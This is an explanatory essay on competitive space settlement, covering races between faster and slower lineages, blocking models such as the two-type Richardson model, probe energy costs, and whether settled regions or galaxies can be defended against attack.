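But every part of the interior was once at the frontier, and whoever was in the lead then probably took it. *Space races* points out that most of a sphere's volume is nearer to its surface than to its centre, and that the average point is three-quarters of the way out. A slower group that led until the region reached half its final radius, then lost the lead everywhere, would keep only an eighth of the volume. So the size of the interior helps slower settlers only where they arrive first or where the leaders leave something worth having.

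### What a slower group keeps

Slower settlers still reach the places close to their own home first. If two groups set out at the same time from different homes, and one spreads at k times the speed of the other, where k is less than 1, the slower group is first to any place whose distance from its own home is less than k times the distance from the faster group's home.

Put the slower group's home at the centre of a set of axes, and the rival's at −d on the x axis. The slower group is then first wherever

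x² + y² + z² < k²[(x + d)² + y² + z²].

Collecting the terms gives

(x − k²d/(1 − k²))² + y² + z² < (kd/(1 − k²))².

This is a ball of radius kd/(1 − k²), whose centre is farther from the rival than the slower group's home is. If the homes are 10 light years apart and the slower group is 2% slower, the boundary lies about 5 light years from its home on the side facing the rival and about 490 on the opposite side.

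To calculate what share of the reachable universe such a ball fills, we need that region's radius. *Space races* puts it at 4.71 billion parsecs, or about 15.4 billion light years, for travel at practically the speed of light.

| Speed penalty | Radius of the slower group's ball | Share of the reachable volume |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 5 trillion light years | Nearly half |
| One in ten billion | 50 billion light years | 44% |
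| One in a billion | 5 billion light years | 3% |
| One in a million | 5 million light years | About 3 parts in 100 billion |
| 2% | About 250 light years | About 4 parts in a trillion trillion |

Where the ball is larger than the reachable universe, the share includes only the part that settlers can reach. Shulman's guess of a trillionth is in the top row, and the lineage in the worked example that spends half its resources on living well is near the bottom.

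The slower group's share collapses once it falls behind by more than the distance between the two homes. With a penalty of one in ten billion, it loses about 1.5 light years over the whole race, much less than the 10 light years between the homes. At one in a billion it loses 15 light years, enough for the faster group to get around behind it. When the loss equals the distance between the homes, the slower group keeps an eighth of the volume. From then on, each doubling of the penalty divides its share by eight.

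The starting distance therefore matters as much as the penalty. If the faster rival started in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, a group with a 2% penalty would be the first to reach everything within a ball about 62 million light years in radius. A fast rival at a neighbouring star is a much greater threat to humane settlers than an equally fast one in another galaxy.

The calculation is an illustration that ignores chance and treats matter as evenly spread. It assumes that the faster group can fly straight past its rival's systems unblocked. Like *Space races*, it also assumes that nobody seizes a claimed system. The expansion of space does not change the shape of the result if both groups regularly restore their speed and we measure all distances as they are today.

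### The value of leaving first

Groups that start from the same star have no distance between them, so a slower one needs to leave earlier. Suppose it leaves T years ahead at speed v₁, and a faster rival follows at v₂. The rival draws level at a distance L where L/v₁ = T + L/v₂, which gives

L = T/(1/v₁ − 1/v₂).

If the first group travels at 99% of the speed of light and has a lead of 1,000 years, rivals travelling near the speed of light overtake it only after about 99,000 light years. A sphere of that radius around the Sun contains the whole disc of the Milky Way. *Space races* uses round figures of 10 billion target stars in our galaxy and 10²² in the reachable universe, so the first group would hold about one in a trillion of the reachable targets.

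*Space races* uses the same relation to calculate how long settlers should wait for a faster ship. Over a billion light years, a gain in speed of one part in a billion justifies a delay of about a year. The relation also gives the head start that a slower group needs to stay ahead as far as the edge of the reachable universe. With a speed penalty of one in a trillion, the group needs less than six days. It needs 15 years at one in a billion and about 156 million years at 1%. No head start within one civilisation could plausibly be as long as that last figure.

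These figures again assume that the late rivals can fly past settled systems without stopping, this time for 99,000 light years. In the worked example, roughly 1% of the remaining probes fail in each light year, so effectively none would survive the journey. The rivals would have to land and build more probes on the way, but the first settlers would already hold the systems the rivals needed. The rivals could use their greater speed only if those settlers left some systems unsettled, sold them fuel or lost a war.

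When hops are short, a head start can be worth far more than the formula suggests. It would protect whichever settlers leave first, whether they are humane or value only growth.

### When settled space blocks the way

The two-type Richardson model, which Häggström and Pemantle introduced in 1998, is a simple probabilistic model of two competitors spreading across an infinite grid in two or more dimensions. Each occupied site spreads to each empty neighbour after a random delay, and each competitor has its own average rate of spread. Occupied sites never change hands, so one competitor's territory blocks the other's path. *The pleasures and pains of studying the two-type Richardson model* (Deijfen and Häggström, 2007) surveys what mathematicians have proved about the model.

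Either type can surround the other and stop its growth, or both can grow forever. If they spread at the same rate, there is some chance that both will grow forever. Häggström and Pemantle proved this in two dimensions, and other mathematicians later extended it to three and more. Häggström and Pemantle also conjectured that the two types cannot both grow forever if their rates differ.

They came close to proving it in 2000. They showed that if we fix one rate and vary the other, the chance that both types grow for ever is zero for all but a countable set of values. A rate picked at random would therefore almost certainly be one that the theorem covers. But the theorem doesn't identify the possible exceptions, so it can't rule out endless growth by both types when their rates differ by exactly 2%. Nobody had proved the full conjecture by 2007, although Deijfen and Häggström had no doubt that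 it was true.

The proof also shows how the slower type loses. If the faster type keeps breaking out beyond the distance the slower one could have reached, it can spiral around the slower type and seal it in before it catches up. A better starting position doesn't prevent this. In *The initial configuration is irrelevant for the possibility of mutual unbounded growth* (2006), Deijfen and Häggström proved that the starting sites don't affect whether both types have a chance of growing for ever, as long as there are finitely many sites and neither type begins surrounded.

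The slower type can still win by luck. Whatever the two rates, it has some chance of enclosing the faster type in the first few moves and then spreading everywhere else unopposed. In space, the order in which the first few dozen probes land could matter more than a small difference in speed.

The race for the reachable universe ends, so a slower group could still hold half of it, even though the same group would certainly end up surrounded on an endless grid.

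### How long it takes to surround someone

Suppose again that the two homes are 10 light years apart, but that neither group can cross the other's territory. The faster group then has to travel around the slower one to reach the places behind it. The boundary between them at first follows the surface of the ball from the earlier calculation, then curls in behind the slower group as a logarithmic spiral, a curve whose distance from the centre grows by the same factor for each degree it turns.

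With a 2% penalty, the spiral closes about 113,000 light years behind the slower group's home. If the faster group could fly straight past, it would take everything beyond 490 light years. The difference is greater for small penalties. With a penalty of one in a thousand, the spiral does not close before the edge of the reachable universe, and the slower group keeps about 14% of the volume. It keeps about 38% with a penalty of one in ten thousand. With a penalty of one in a billion, it keeps nearly half, compared with 3% if the faster group could fly straight past.

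The faster group gains ground slowly because the boundary turns by the same angle each time the distance doubles. At a 2% penalty, that angle is about 8 degrees, so it takes about 11 doublings to turn the 90 degrees needed to close the gap. At a 0.1% penalty, the angle is less than 2 degrees. A region 10 light years in radius can double in radius only about 30 times before it fills the reachable universe.

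Real settlement would fall somewhere between the two calculations. Within a galaxy, a wide belt of settled systems could block probes that must stop every few hundred light years, although the probes might jump over a narrow belt. Between galaxies there is almost nothing to occupy, so a slower group could not block access to the space behind it, and the ball is the better approximation.

Lavrentovich and Nelson (2014), in *Survival Probabilities at Spherical Frontiers*, found similar spirals in a model of growing tumours and microbial colonies. They simulated a ball of cells in which only the outer layer could divide. The empty site nearest the centre was filled first, and neighbouring cells competed to fill it with odds that depended on their growth rates. The researchers tracked a mutant's descendants, which formed a patch on the surface.

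For a mutant that grows as fast as its neighbours, the main danger is chance. The edges of its patch wander at random, and the patch disappears if they meet. On a growing ball, the stretching surface carries the edges apart. When the initial radius was ten cells, neutral mutants were at least 100 times as likely to survive on a growing ball as on one that replaced its surface cells but stayed the same size. A humane lineage with a negligible speed penalty might benefit in the same way. If it survived the first few generations, it would probably keep part of the frontier permanently.

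A slower mutant has no such security, because the edges of its patch spiral towards each other. In the long run, it survives only if it happens to spread all the way around the ball before they meet. But the edges close in very slowly. When Lavrentovich and Nelson gave mutants a 2% disadvantage, the mutants' chance of survival was still falling at the end of the longest runs.

If the rule that fits the faster mutants in the cell model also governs slower ones, a group with a 2% disadvantage would lose about 5.6 degrees of the frontier each time the radius doubled. A group that began with half the frontier would then last for 32 doublings, more than the reachable universe has room for. The calculation for settlers gave only 11 doublings. One reason for the difference is that the cell model keeps the surface smooth, as surface tension would, so faster cells can't bulge ahead and curl around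 their neighbours. Nothing would hold back fast probes in this way, so slower settlers should expect to be enclosed sooner than slower cells.

### Faster settlers from within

Slower settlers would not be entirely safe even if they filled every system around the home star. In *The two-type Richardson model with unbounded initial configurations* (2007), Deijfen and Häggström placed a single site of one type in an infinite flat wall of the other. If the lone type spreads even slightly faster, it has some chance of growing forever, by spreading straight outward before its neighbours can close around it. It has no chance if it is equally fast or slower.

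A head start therefore protects humane settlers from latecomers behind the frontier, but not from their own colonies on it. A colony that found a better engine, or came to care only about speed, would already have empty space in front of it. If one frontier colony's values drifted in this way, it could take most of the territory ahead before the others reached it, although they would keep what they had already settled.

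The proportions could also come out differently because space is much less regular than a grid. Deijfen and Häggström built irregular networks on which two types of unequal speed can both grow forever, by designing some parts to suit each type. They describe these networks as highly unsymmetrical and even ugly, and they still expect that two such types cannot both grow forever on regular networks. But stars and galaxies are clumped, and their resources differ. Settlers who were slow in rich regions might be quick in poor ones, perhaps because they could build probes from comets while their rivals needed large planets. A lineage that was slower only in some regions could then have lasting room to expand, but one that was slower everywhere would not.

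### A small share of a very large universe

Even without blocked routes or a head start, a slower group could sustain an enormous population. *Space races* uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year for our neighbourhood. At that density, a group with a 2% penalty keeps a ball of space containing about 250,000 systems. If each system supported only as many people as Earth does today, the total would be about two thousand trillion. Moravec imagines much denser living, in which the atoms of one solar system could store 10³⁰ cities, each with a million humanlike inhabitants.

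Those 250,000 systems would be only about one in 40 million billion of the stars within reach. That might be enough for someone who mainly wants humanlike societies to continue, with room to flourish and little risk that one disaster could end them all. But if every additional galaxy of good lives matters as much as the last, almost all the possible value would be lost.

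## What speed costs and how long the race lasts

How much territory generous settlers lose depends on how much faster their rivals can expand with the resources they save. If more resources always bring more speed, and the race lasts for thousands of generations of colonies, small sacrifices add up and the most ruthless lineage takes nearly everything. But physics might impose a top speed that settlers can reach with modest resources. Generous and ruthless settlers would then travel equally fast, and if their probes covered most of the distance in a single flight, selection would act over only a few generations.

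### The price of speed

In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg works out the best that any technology could do. Suppose settlers own resources of mass R and can turn matter into energy without waste. They build probes from a fraction f of those resources and use the rest to launch them, which gives them (1 − f)Rc² of energy, where c is the speed of light. The launch takes (γ − 1)fRc². Here γ is the Lorentz factor, 1/√(1 − v²/c²), which equals 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as its speed v approaches c. Setting the two energies equal gives γ = 1/f, so the speed is

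v = c√(1 − f²).

The probes must also stop at their destination. A probe that brakes with a rocket has to carry the fuel from launch. Even a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, needs a launch mass of 3.7 times the payload to stop from a Lorentz factor of 2, and 19.9 times to stop from a factor of 10. The last column of the table shows how much speed a lineage loses if it sends the same probes with half the launch energy and uses the other half to live well.

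| Lorentz factor | Resources made into probes | Speed | Launch mass per ton of payload | Penalty for using half the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.866c | 3.7 tons | 14% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.943c | 5.8 tons | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.995c | 19.9 tons | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99995c | 200 tons | 0.015% |

After both costs, the share of the original resources that arrives as payload equals the fraction by which the probes' speed falls short of the speed of light. That share is 13.4% at a Lorentz factor of 2 and 0.5% at 10. Each time settlers halve the gap to light speed, they also halve the payload they deliver, and they gain less time than from the previous halving. Over 10,000 light years, probes with a Lorentz factor of 10 arrive about 1,500 years earlier than probes with a factor of 2. Going from 10 to 100 gains another 50 years.

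Generous settlers therefore lose less speed as everyone grows richer. But even the smallest penalty in the table would leave them a negligible share of the reachable universe if a faster rival set out from a neighbouring star and could fly past them. Diminishing returns would protect them only if both sides could reach the same maximum speed.

### Where speed runs out

Engines might provide one. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) assume that a self-copying machine could weigh 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms. They point out that a one-gram acorn can build an oak. They then calculate how heavy the whole probe must be at launch for a rocket to bring those 30 grams to rest.

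| Speed | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 79 grams | 20 kilograms | 31 tons |
| 0.8c | 208 grams | 13.6 tons | 32 million tons |
| 0.99c | 3.2 kilograms | 1.3 billion tons | 1.5 times the mass of Jupiter |

With fusion, going from 0.8c to 0.99c multiplies the launch mass by more than 90 million, so all settlers would probably fly at about the same speed. With antimatter, the same increase in speed multiplies the launch mass by only 15, which a ruthless lineage might accept more readily than a generous one. Either lineage could save fuel by braking against a galaxy's magnetic field or, on the longest journeys, by letting the expansion of space slow the probe, though that would make the journey even longer.

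Dust limits light probes to much lower speeds than heavy ones. *Space races* uses a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram to illustrate the hazard. By Sandberg's formula, hitting such a grain at 13% of the speed of light would give a 30-gram probe enough energy to break every chemical bond in it. A 10-kilogram probe could reach 97% of the speed of light before a collision did the same. Nobody knows how common such grains are. Conventional models of interstellar dust contain hardly any, but some more recent results suggest there may be more.

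The thin gas between the stars also heats a fast probe. At a Lorentz factor of 2, each square metre of its front receives 46 kilowatts, more than thirty times as much as from sunlight at the Earth. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a factor of about 12. A metre-long cylinder with a front of one square centimetre could reach a factor of 96 before getting that hot, because its small front hits little gas and its long sides radiate the heat. At these top speeds, the cylinder would finish a journey of 10,000 light years about 33 years before the cube.

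These limits are probably a ceiling for machines made of ordinary matter, but settlers could raise it with better designs and heavier shields. Once someone has invented a better design, humane settlers can copy it without giving anything up. A heavier shield takes resources from every probe they launch, so competition over shielding selects against using those resources for anything else.

### What passengers would cost

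Armstrong and Sandberg's figures also show why human crews would struggle. They imagine a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun that powers the launch of two fusion-braked probes at 0.8c towards each of 762 million galaxies. The swarm could supply the energy in six hours if each payload were 30 grams, but would need 11,400 years if each were 500 tons. In six hours, it could send 500-ton payloads to only about 46 galaxies.

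The 500-ton figure is the weight of a robot probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very conservative assumptions. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a ship with human couples, life support and a factory to weigh thousands of tons. If each ship weighed 5,000 tons, the launches would take 114,000 years. A rival who sent 30-gram payloads at the same speed could be 90,000 light years away before the last crew left. On these assumptions, carrying a crew would mean a long delay or few destinations, even if the ships were just as fast.

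People stored as data would weigh almost nothing. If a record of one brain takes 100 terabytes, a gram of diamond that encoded data in two kinds of carbon atom could hold the population of Britain and nearly all the world's data. At the density of DNA, which is more plausible, a gram would hold roughly a million people. A 30-gram probe could therefore carry a whole society without losing much speed, if nobody needed to be awake on the way. The settlers would still have to know how to make such records and how to revive the people on arrival.

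### Gathering before the dash

Launching at once is not always the quickest way to arrive. In an example from *Space races*, two groups from the same solar system compete for a target 200 light years away. The richer group has 80% of the system's resources, launches immediately at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. The other group's 20% is enough for only 0.55c, so a direct flight would take 361 years.

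The poorer group instead spreads to the nearest stars and collects their resources. In t years at speed v it reaches a volume of (4π/3)v³t³, and Sandberg assumes that each cubic light year contains 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources. After 12 years it has spread 6.6 light years in every direction and has nearly five solar systems' worth. It pools them to travel at more than 98% of the speed of light and arrives 214 years after the start, 26 years ahead of its rival. If it gathered for less than seven years, it would still be too slow to win, and if it gathered for more than 40, its rival's head start would be too long to overcome.

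This victory depends on the group using the new resources as soon as it reaches them. Sandberg recognises that a delay could defeat the strategy. He and Armstrong had earlier estimated that it takes about 40 years to put a new system's resources to work. In this example, that delay would push the arrival back to about year 255, and the richer group would win. Over a distance of 1,000 light years, however, the gatherers would arrive more than 140 years ahead even with the delay.

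The richer group could also have gathered resources before launching, and faster than its rival, which is why Sandberg calls its immediate launch a major strategic mistake. If both sides play well, the one with more resources still wins. But because winning can require waiting, haste for its own sake may be a handicap. A long race will therefore probably include at least one generation of colonies near home before the main launch.

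### Two generations or thousands

In the earlier worked example, Hanson's probes need about 330 generations to cross the Milky Way, even though each flies much farther than the distance between neighbouring stars. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would need only two or three generations to claim nearly every star in the reachable universe, because each probe that reaches a galaxy builds its own swarm of collectors and then launches probes at all the surrounding stars almost at once.

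Armstrong and Sandberg argue against Hanson that so few generations give colonists little chance to evolve towards reckless expansion. They add that the founders would find it easier to control the whole project.

The same model can produce both pictures. In the worked example, 1% of the remaining probes fail in each light year, and the best hop is 300 light years. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 31 unshielded probes would have to leave at 0.99c for one to survive the journey to the most distant galaxies reachable at that speed, more than 13 billion light years away. That is a loss of about one probe in four billion per light year. If that rate replaces the 1% and nothing else changes, the best hop is nearly 12 billion light years, most of the way to the edge of the reachable universe. Much of the disagreement about how many generations there would be therefore depends on how many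 probes fail on the way.

Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumption about dust as one of the most vulnerable parts of the design. The number of launches needed grows exponentially with the density of dangerous grains. With ten times as many grains, it would take about 700 trillion launches, instead of 31, for one probe to survive. Matter is much denser inside galaxies than between them. They concede that launching the whole project from the Sun may be impossible, and suggest staging points several thousand light years outside the Milky Way.

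Settlers might therefore need many short hops within a galaxy and only one to reach the next. If every intergalactic probe left from near home, the races inside each galaxy would not affect who settled the others. But if settlers raced across each galaxy and launched from its far side, the winners in one galaxy would send the founders to the next, and the effects of the races would build up.

Slower probes would gain from stopping to regain speed, because the expansion of space slows them. A probe launched once at 0.5c can reach about 4 billion light years. According to *Space races*, an extra boost every billion years would extend this to 7.5 billion, and continuous boosts to 7.7 billion. Probes could therefore get nearly all the benefit from very infrequent stops, which keeps the number of generations small.

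Competition could spoil the plan of sending one probe to each galaxy. A probe that lands in the middle of a galaxy 100,000 light years across needs at least 50,000 years to reach the outer stars. A rival that sends separate probes to the outer regions could arrive 20,000 years later and still take everything more than 20,000 light years from the landing site, about 84% of a flat, even disc. The first group could prevent this by sending more probes to each galaxy, which would use more resources at the start but further reduce the number of generations.

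### Whether the race is decided at home

The first launch matters more in a race with few generations. In the simplest case in *Space races*, two groups leave the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans. The richer group sends equally heavy probes to the same destinations but uses more energy, so its probes travel faster and it wins every destination. A group with 51% of the resources could therefore take everything, until both sides reach the speed limit. Under the strategy-stealing argument, a majority could expect only its proportional share.

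Secrecy can help a poorer group win some targets. For example, a group with a fifth of the resources might face a rival that spreads the other four-fifths evenly over all the targets. If the poorer group secretly concentrates on just under a quarter of them, it can spend more on each than its rival does and reach them first. A rival that suspected this would vary its spending unpredictably, which would reduce the poorer group's expected winnings but need not eliminate them.

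The contest for the home system's energy could end quickly. Armstrong and Sandberg describe machines that take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors, which then power more mining. Starting with one square kilometre of panels, the machines finish in 31 years, and they remove most of the planet in the last four. The collecting area more than triples each year on average, so an equally capable rival that started a year late would have less than a third of the leader's power. The leader might then build closer to the Sun, shade its rival's collectors, and stop other ships from leaving. Whoever controlled the Sun's output could therefore decide, before anyone reached another star, who would settle the galaxy. Someone might win even earlier by using advanced artificial intelligence or self-copying machines to take control of Earth.

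There are good reasons to doubt this. If growth is so fast that a year's delay would lose the race, no rival with the same machines would wait a year to use them. A small group could hardly get ahead in secret either, because the machines do not exist yet and developing them might take a larger effort than the Apollo programme. The collectors would have to survive years of radiation, and some would have to send power across planetary distances. Armstrong and Sandberg chose their figures to show that the project was possible, so the 31 years are not a forecast. Growth on Earth might also be fast enough to produce a winner first, and the contest for the Sun would then change little. As the gathering example shows, a group that leaves home with a small share can also overtake a richer one that chooses a poor strategy.

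If one group did win the competition within the solar system, selection for speed between the stars would hardly matter. Whether sentience and human values spread would depend on what that group wanted and whether its goals stayed the same during the journey. The slow selection pressure that worries Hanson matters most if several independent groups leave the solar system and none can stop the others.

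### How much the race would burn

Hanson's model does not estimate what fraction of all resources the race would consume, although his phrase "burning the cosmic commons" suggests a huge loss. *Space races* suggests that speed alone would use very little of them. Sandberg calculates that the mass and energy of one solar system could launch more than 5,000 tons towards each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light. This assumes perfect conversion of matter into energy and ignores losses to dust.

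Launching probes at much higher speeds would still use only a small part of the resources settlers could reach. The energy for a launch grows roughly in proportion to the Lorentz factor, while the resources within a sphere grow as the cube of its radius. At a Lorentz factor of 100 million, the faint radiation left over from the early universe becomes a severe problem for probes. Sandberg finds that to launch them that fast, settlers would need to harvest a sphere only 464 times as wide as for a factor of 2. If one solar system is enough for the slower launch, the faster one needs 100 million systems, or about 1% of the target stars in the Milky Way.

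That calculation keeps the mass of each probe fixed. If the probes also had to brake with perfect rockets, each would weigh about 50 million times as much as at a factor of 2, and the total would rise to far more than a galaxy's worth of stars, though still only around one in two million of those reachable. Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources, which supports Greenblatt's suspicion that a locust would gain little by burning more.

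Sandberg allows that settlers could rationally use almost any amount of resources on very large numbers of probes in two situations. The first is when a route is so dangerous that only an enormous fleet gets anything through. The second is when rivals have all reached the speed limit. Each extra probe then gives settlers another chance to arrive first by luck or to survive where a competitor's probe fails.

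The lottery could be very wasteful. If each side's chance of winning a target is proportional to the number of probes it sends, the contest has the same form as Wei Dai's game, in which two players each own half a galaxy and each burn half of what they have. A speed ceiling therefore keeps rivals from outrunning generous settlers, but rivals could still win more targets by sending more probes. The waste would be smaller if the first few probes made success almost certain, or if nearly all the targets were too far from the rival's bases for close finishes.

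Sandberg also warns that some forms of settlement could be harmful. Groups that are far enough apart can no longer enforce agreements, so bad or missing rules could lead to lasting waste if nobody fixed them before contact was lost. In earlier work, he and two colleagues argued that resources are most valuable if used in the very distant future, when a colder universe would allow far more computation for the same energy. On that view, using them too early could reduce what can be done with them by a factor of 10³⁰. If settlers who had finished racing burned everything else for fear that a neighbour would take it, the fuel for the race might be only a small part of the loss.

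## Whether a settled region can be defended

Settlers who are sure they can keep what they own have no reason to burn it before a neighbour can take it. Humane societies behind the frontier need the same assurance, because a large interior is no use to them if better-armed rivals can evict them.

Suppose an attacker has to spend k units of energy for every unit the defenders spend. Defence dominance means that k is large. An attacker who wants a region for its resources will not spend more than the region is worth, so the defenders can hold it with 1/k of its value. If k is 1,000, they need 0.1% of that value and can spend the rest on living well. If k is 10, they need 10%. If k is 1, they need all of it, and settlers who put anything into music or care for the old eventually lose their homes to rivals who put everything into weapons. Selection would then act in settled regions as well as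 at the frontier.

### Weapons that could cross between galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each side controls its whole galaxy and has every technology that the known laws of physics allow. He considers lasers, fast missiles and invasion fleets.

The lasers would draw on Dyson spheres, which are shells or swarms of collectors that capture most of a star's light. Spheres across a galaxy could together put about 10³⁵ watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius. Blowing the Earth apart takes roughly 10³² joules, so the lasers could do it in about a millisecond (Millidge gives ten microseconds, but his own figures imply a hundred times longer). Nobody would have any warning, because no signal of the attack could arrive before the beam.

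However, the attackers must aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets follow predictable paths, so they are easy to hit, but a habitat with an engine could be almost anywhere by then.

How much this protects a habitat depends on how far the habitat moves. Melting a steel hull a metre thick takes about 10 billion joules per square metre. If the habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, which is slower than a walk, the attackers need about two hours to burn every place it might have reached. If it changes its speed by one kilometre per second, they need about 250 years. To catch habitats scattered across a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, they would have to burn over its whole face, which would take more than two billion years.

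*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a physics critique of Millidge's essay, objects that laser beams spread out. Light of wavelength λ from an emitter of width D covers a spot of radius 1.22λL/D after travelling a distance L. With near-infrared light and an emitter 1,000 kilometres wide, the spot would be 29 million kilometres in radius. The critique treats this as a major error, but a whole galaxy's lasers would still light that spot nearly 30 billion times as brightly as the Sun lights the Earth. The attackers could also use a wider emitter. Focusing the light on a spot 300 kilometres in radius would require an emitter nearly two-thirds as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which is smaller than many Dyson spheres would be.

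Missiles can correct their aim as they approach, so they are the better weapon against moving habitats. But defenders get warning, since a missile travelling from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. They only need to knock it slightly off course, because space is so empty that it will then probably never hit anything. They can blind its sensors with a laser and boil material off one side to push it away.

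According to the critique, this push would probably take a lot of energy. In its example, deflecting a million-ton missile one light hour from a target 100 kilometres across takes an estimated 10²⁰ joules, but launching that missile at 90% of the speed of light takes more than 10²⁶ joules. The defenders could miss a million times for every hit before they had used as much energy as the attackers.

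A large enough wave could still overwhelm them. In ten years, one Sun-like star gives off enough energy to launch a billion such missiles. A laser station that first detects them a light hour away has 4,000 seconds to act, so if it deflects a thousand a second, it can stop four million. Stopping a billion that arrived together would take 250 stations, or sensors that detected them much farther out. Millidge therefore recommends a dense network of sensors and lasers, with clouds of dust along the likely approaches to damage missiles and make them visible.

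Invasion fleets have the worst prospects, because they must slow down. A braking rocket would point its exhaust at the defenders for perhaps thousands of years, making surprise unlikely. A magnetic sail brakes without fuel but glows as it drags through thin gas. Any invaders who survived would then face an industrial civilisation while their own supplies were millions of years' travel away.

An attacker would do best to map the other galaxy over millions of years and time its missiles and lasers to arrive together. It would then have to keep firing without knowing the result, because news of the damage would take another 2.5 million years to return. If the bombardment broke the defenders' sensor network, small self-copying probes might settle in the wreckage and build their own lasers. Millidge thinks prepared defenders could prevent this. He expects that even a machine whose only goal was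 to make paper clips would stay in its own galaxy, because conquest would use up more resources than it gained. Wiblin calls the likely result a patchwork, in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first.

### What safety demands of the settlers

Millidge's defenders are hard to kill because they take hydrogen out of their stars, store it in billions of moving habitats and treat anything on a fixed orbit as expendable. Living this way rules out towns on planets and uses energy less efficiently than Dyson spheres would.

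Dodging also uses fuel. If a habitat's exhaust leaves at 1% of the speed of light, changing its speed by one kilometre per second every million years uses up 28% of its mass in a billion years. Millidge suggests a change of orbit every few thousand years. A habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second every 5,000 years would lose half its mass every ten million years unless it could refuel or use the gravity of passing stars.

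A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* puts the chance of defence dominance at about 80%, and so estimates that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose only about 20% of the future's value. The reader argues that space is large and slow to cross, so whoever reaches resources first can protect them with a small fraction of what they own. The reader also raises a serious counterargument, that the most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge. To stay safe, settlers would then have to give up the best way of using a star, even if weapons took few resources to build. The reader doesn't estimate that loss, so the 20% figure may be too low.

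Humanlike settlers may lose less by dispersing than very large artificial minds. A planet-sized mind has to keep its parts close together to think quickly, which makes it a good target, while a human community needs only a modest habitat. In a 2023 interview, Sandberg and Wiblin discuss Gerard O'Neill's plans for rotating habitats, which could hold people, plants and a working ecosystem. Humanlike life could therefore survive in a galaxy at war, though not on the surface of a planet.

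Human values might be harder to preserve, because habitats that stay far apart for safety also communicate slowly. Their cultures can drift, which gives selection more variation to act on. To stop this, or to catch enemy probes, somebody would have to watch every large movement of matter in the galaxy, and the owners of a network able to do that could also use it to enforce whatever they wanted.

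### Galaxies, stars and single systems

Distance gives defenders their advantage, so the advantage is much weaker between neighbouring stars. The table assumes that the same steel hull changes speed by one kilometre per second just after the light that the attackers see has left it. The attackers use 10³⁵ watts between galaxies and the output of one Sun-like star in the other two cases.

| Distance to the attacker | Age of the information when the beam lands | Time needed to burn every place the habitat could be | Warning of a missile at 0.9c |
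|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | About 250 years | 280,000 years |
| 10 light years | 20 years | About a year | 13 months |
| 15 light minutes | Half an hour | Less than a millisecond | 100 seconds |

A habitat 10 light years from its enemy would also have to dodge far more often. If it changed its speed by a kilometre per second every 20 years, it would lose half its mass in about 42,000 years. Sandberg points out that a laser spread over a whole solar system would do no harm, but an attacker could sweep a narrow beam across the system instead. With the full output of one star, the beam could melt every unshielded hull out to the distance of Neptune in about fifty years. The defenders would need thick shields, homes among distant comets or the ability to strike back in the same way.

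Millidge still gives defenders a small advantage at this range. The calculation above fits Hanson's assumption that an attacker may have the resources to destroy a single system but would use more to conquer one than it would gain. Burning a neighbour's system is feasible, but the attacker would use fifty years of starlight and gain only a ruined system.

Within a single star system, nobody can dodge a laser for long, and defence depends mainly on who has more power. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that Earth's whole economy could not compete with a swarm of collectors around the Sun. Humane settlers who share a system with a stronger rival can hardly rely on distance for protection.

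Sandberg thinks safety may rise, fall and rise again with distance. Earth orbit is dangerous because everything in it is close and moves fast. Planets are farther apart, and a missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, so its target has time to move. Once people can travel easily between stars, each system may become vulnerable again. On the largest scale, the expansion of space carries regions apart until no weapon can cross between them.

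### Attackers who don't want the resources

Sandberg argues in *Space races* that defenders who can't stop an invasion might still make it worthless by destroying what the invader came for. A credible threat to destroy most of it can be enough. If conquest would use up a tenth of a region's value, the invader would gain nothing if the defenders ruined 90% of what's there.

Humane people would find it hard to threaten to wreck their own homes. In Wei Dai's game, the generous player surrenders because she prefers a tolerable defeat to ruin. Humane people could give the decision to a machine that nobody can overrule, but the machine might destroy them by mistake.

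A scorched-earth policy also fails completely against someone who wants the region destroyed. Sandberg gives the example of a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering and lives beside one that causes pain. The first would want to take resources away from the second, whether or not it could use them. If the second burned everything, the first would have succeeded without further effort. Locusts are a less clear case, because a locust that wants to keep growing can't grow on ruins, but one that only wants resources consumed would be satisfied.

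Attackers like these undermine the calculation with k, because the value of the region no longer limits what they will spend. Millidge assumes two roughly equal galaxies, and his critic objects that unequal sides are more likely. The inequality matters little if the invader wants resources, since even a richer invader has no reason to spend more than the region is worth, but it could decide the war if the invader wants destruction. The slower lineage with 250,000 systems, described earlier, might face rivals with 40 million billion times as many stars. If they all attacked, even a million-to-one advantage in defence would not save it.

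Wiblin offers two reasons why an ideological attacker might hold back. A long bombardment would be visible across much of the universe and might provoke other civilisations to fight the attacker. If the attacker wanted its neighbour to stop some practice, it could probably achieve this with fewer resources through negotiation or trade. The second reason would help Sandberg's pain-averse civilisation, but neither would restrain an attacker that simply hated its neighbour and had no one to fear.

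### Whether fear would cause wars anyway

*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) includes the argument that we should settle space because we have a duty to ensure humanity's survival, which in the long run requires us to leave Earth. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlement would instead endanger survival. Separated settlers would develop into posthuman species with different bodies, feelings and beliefs, and could not easily judge one another's intentions. No government could keep order among them, because light takes too long to travel between them. Each would know that the others had terrible weapons, and so would have a reason to strike first.

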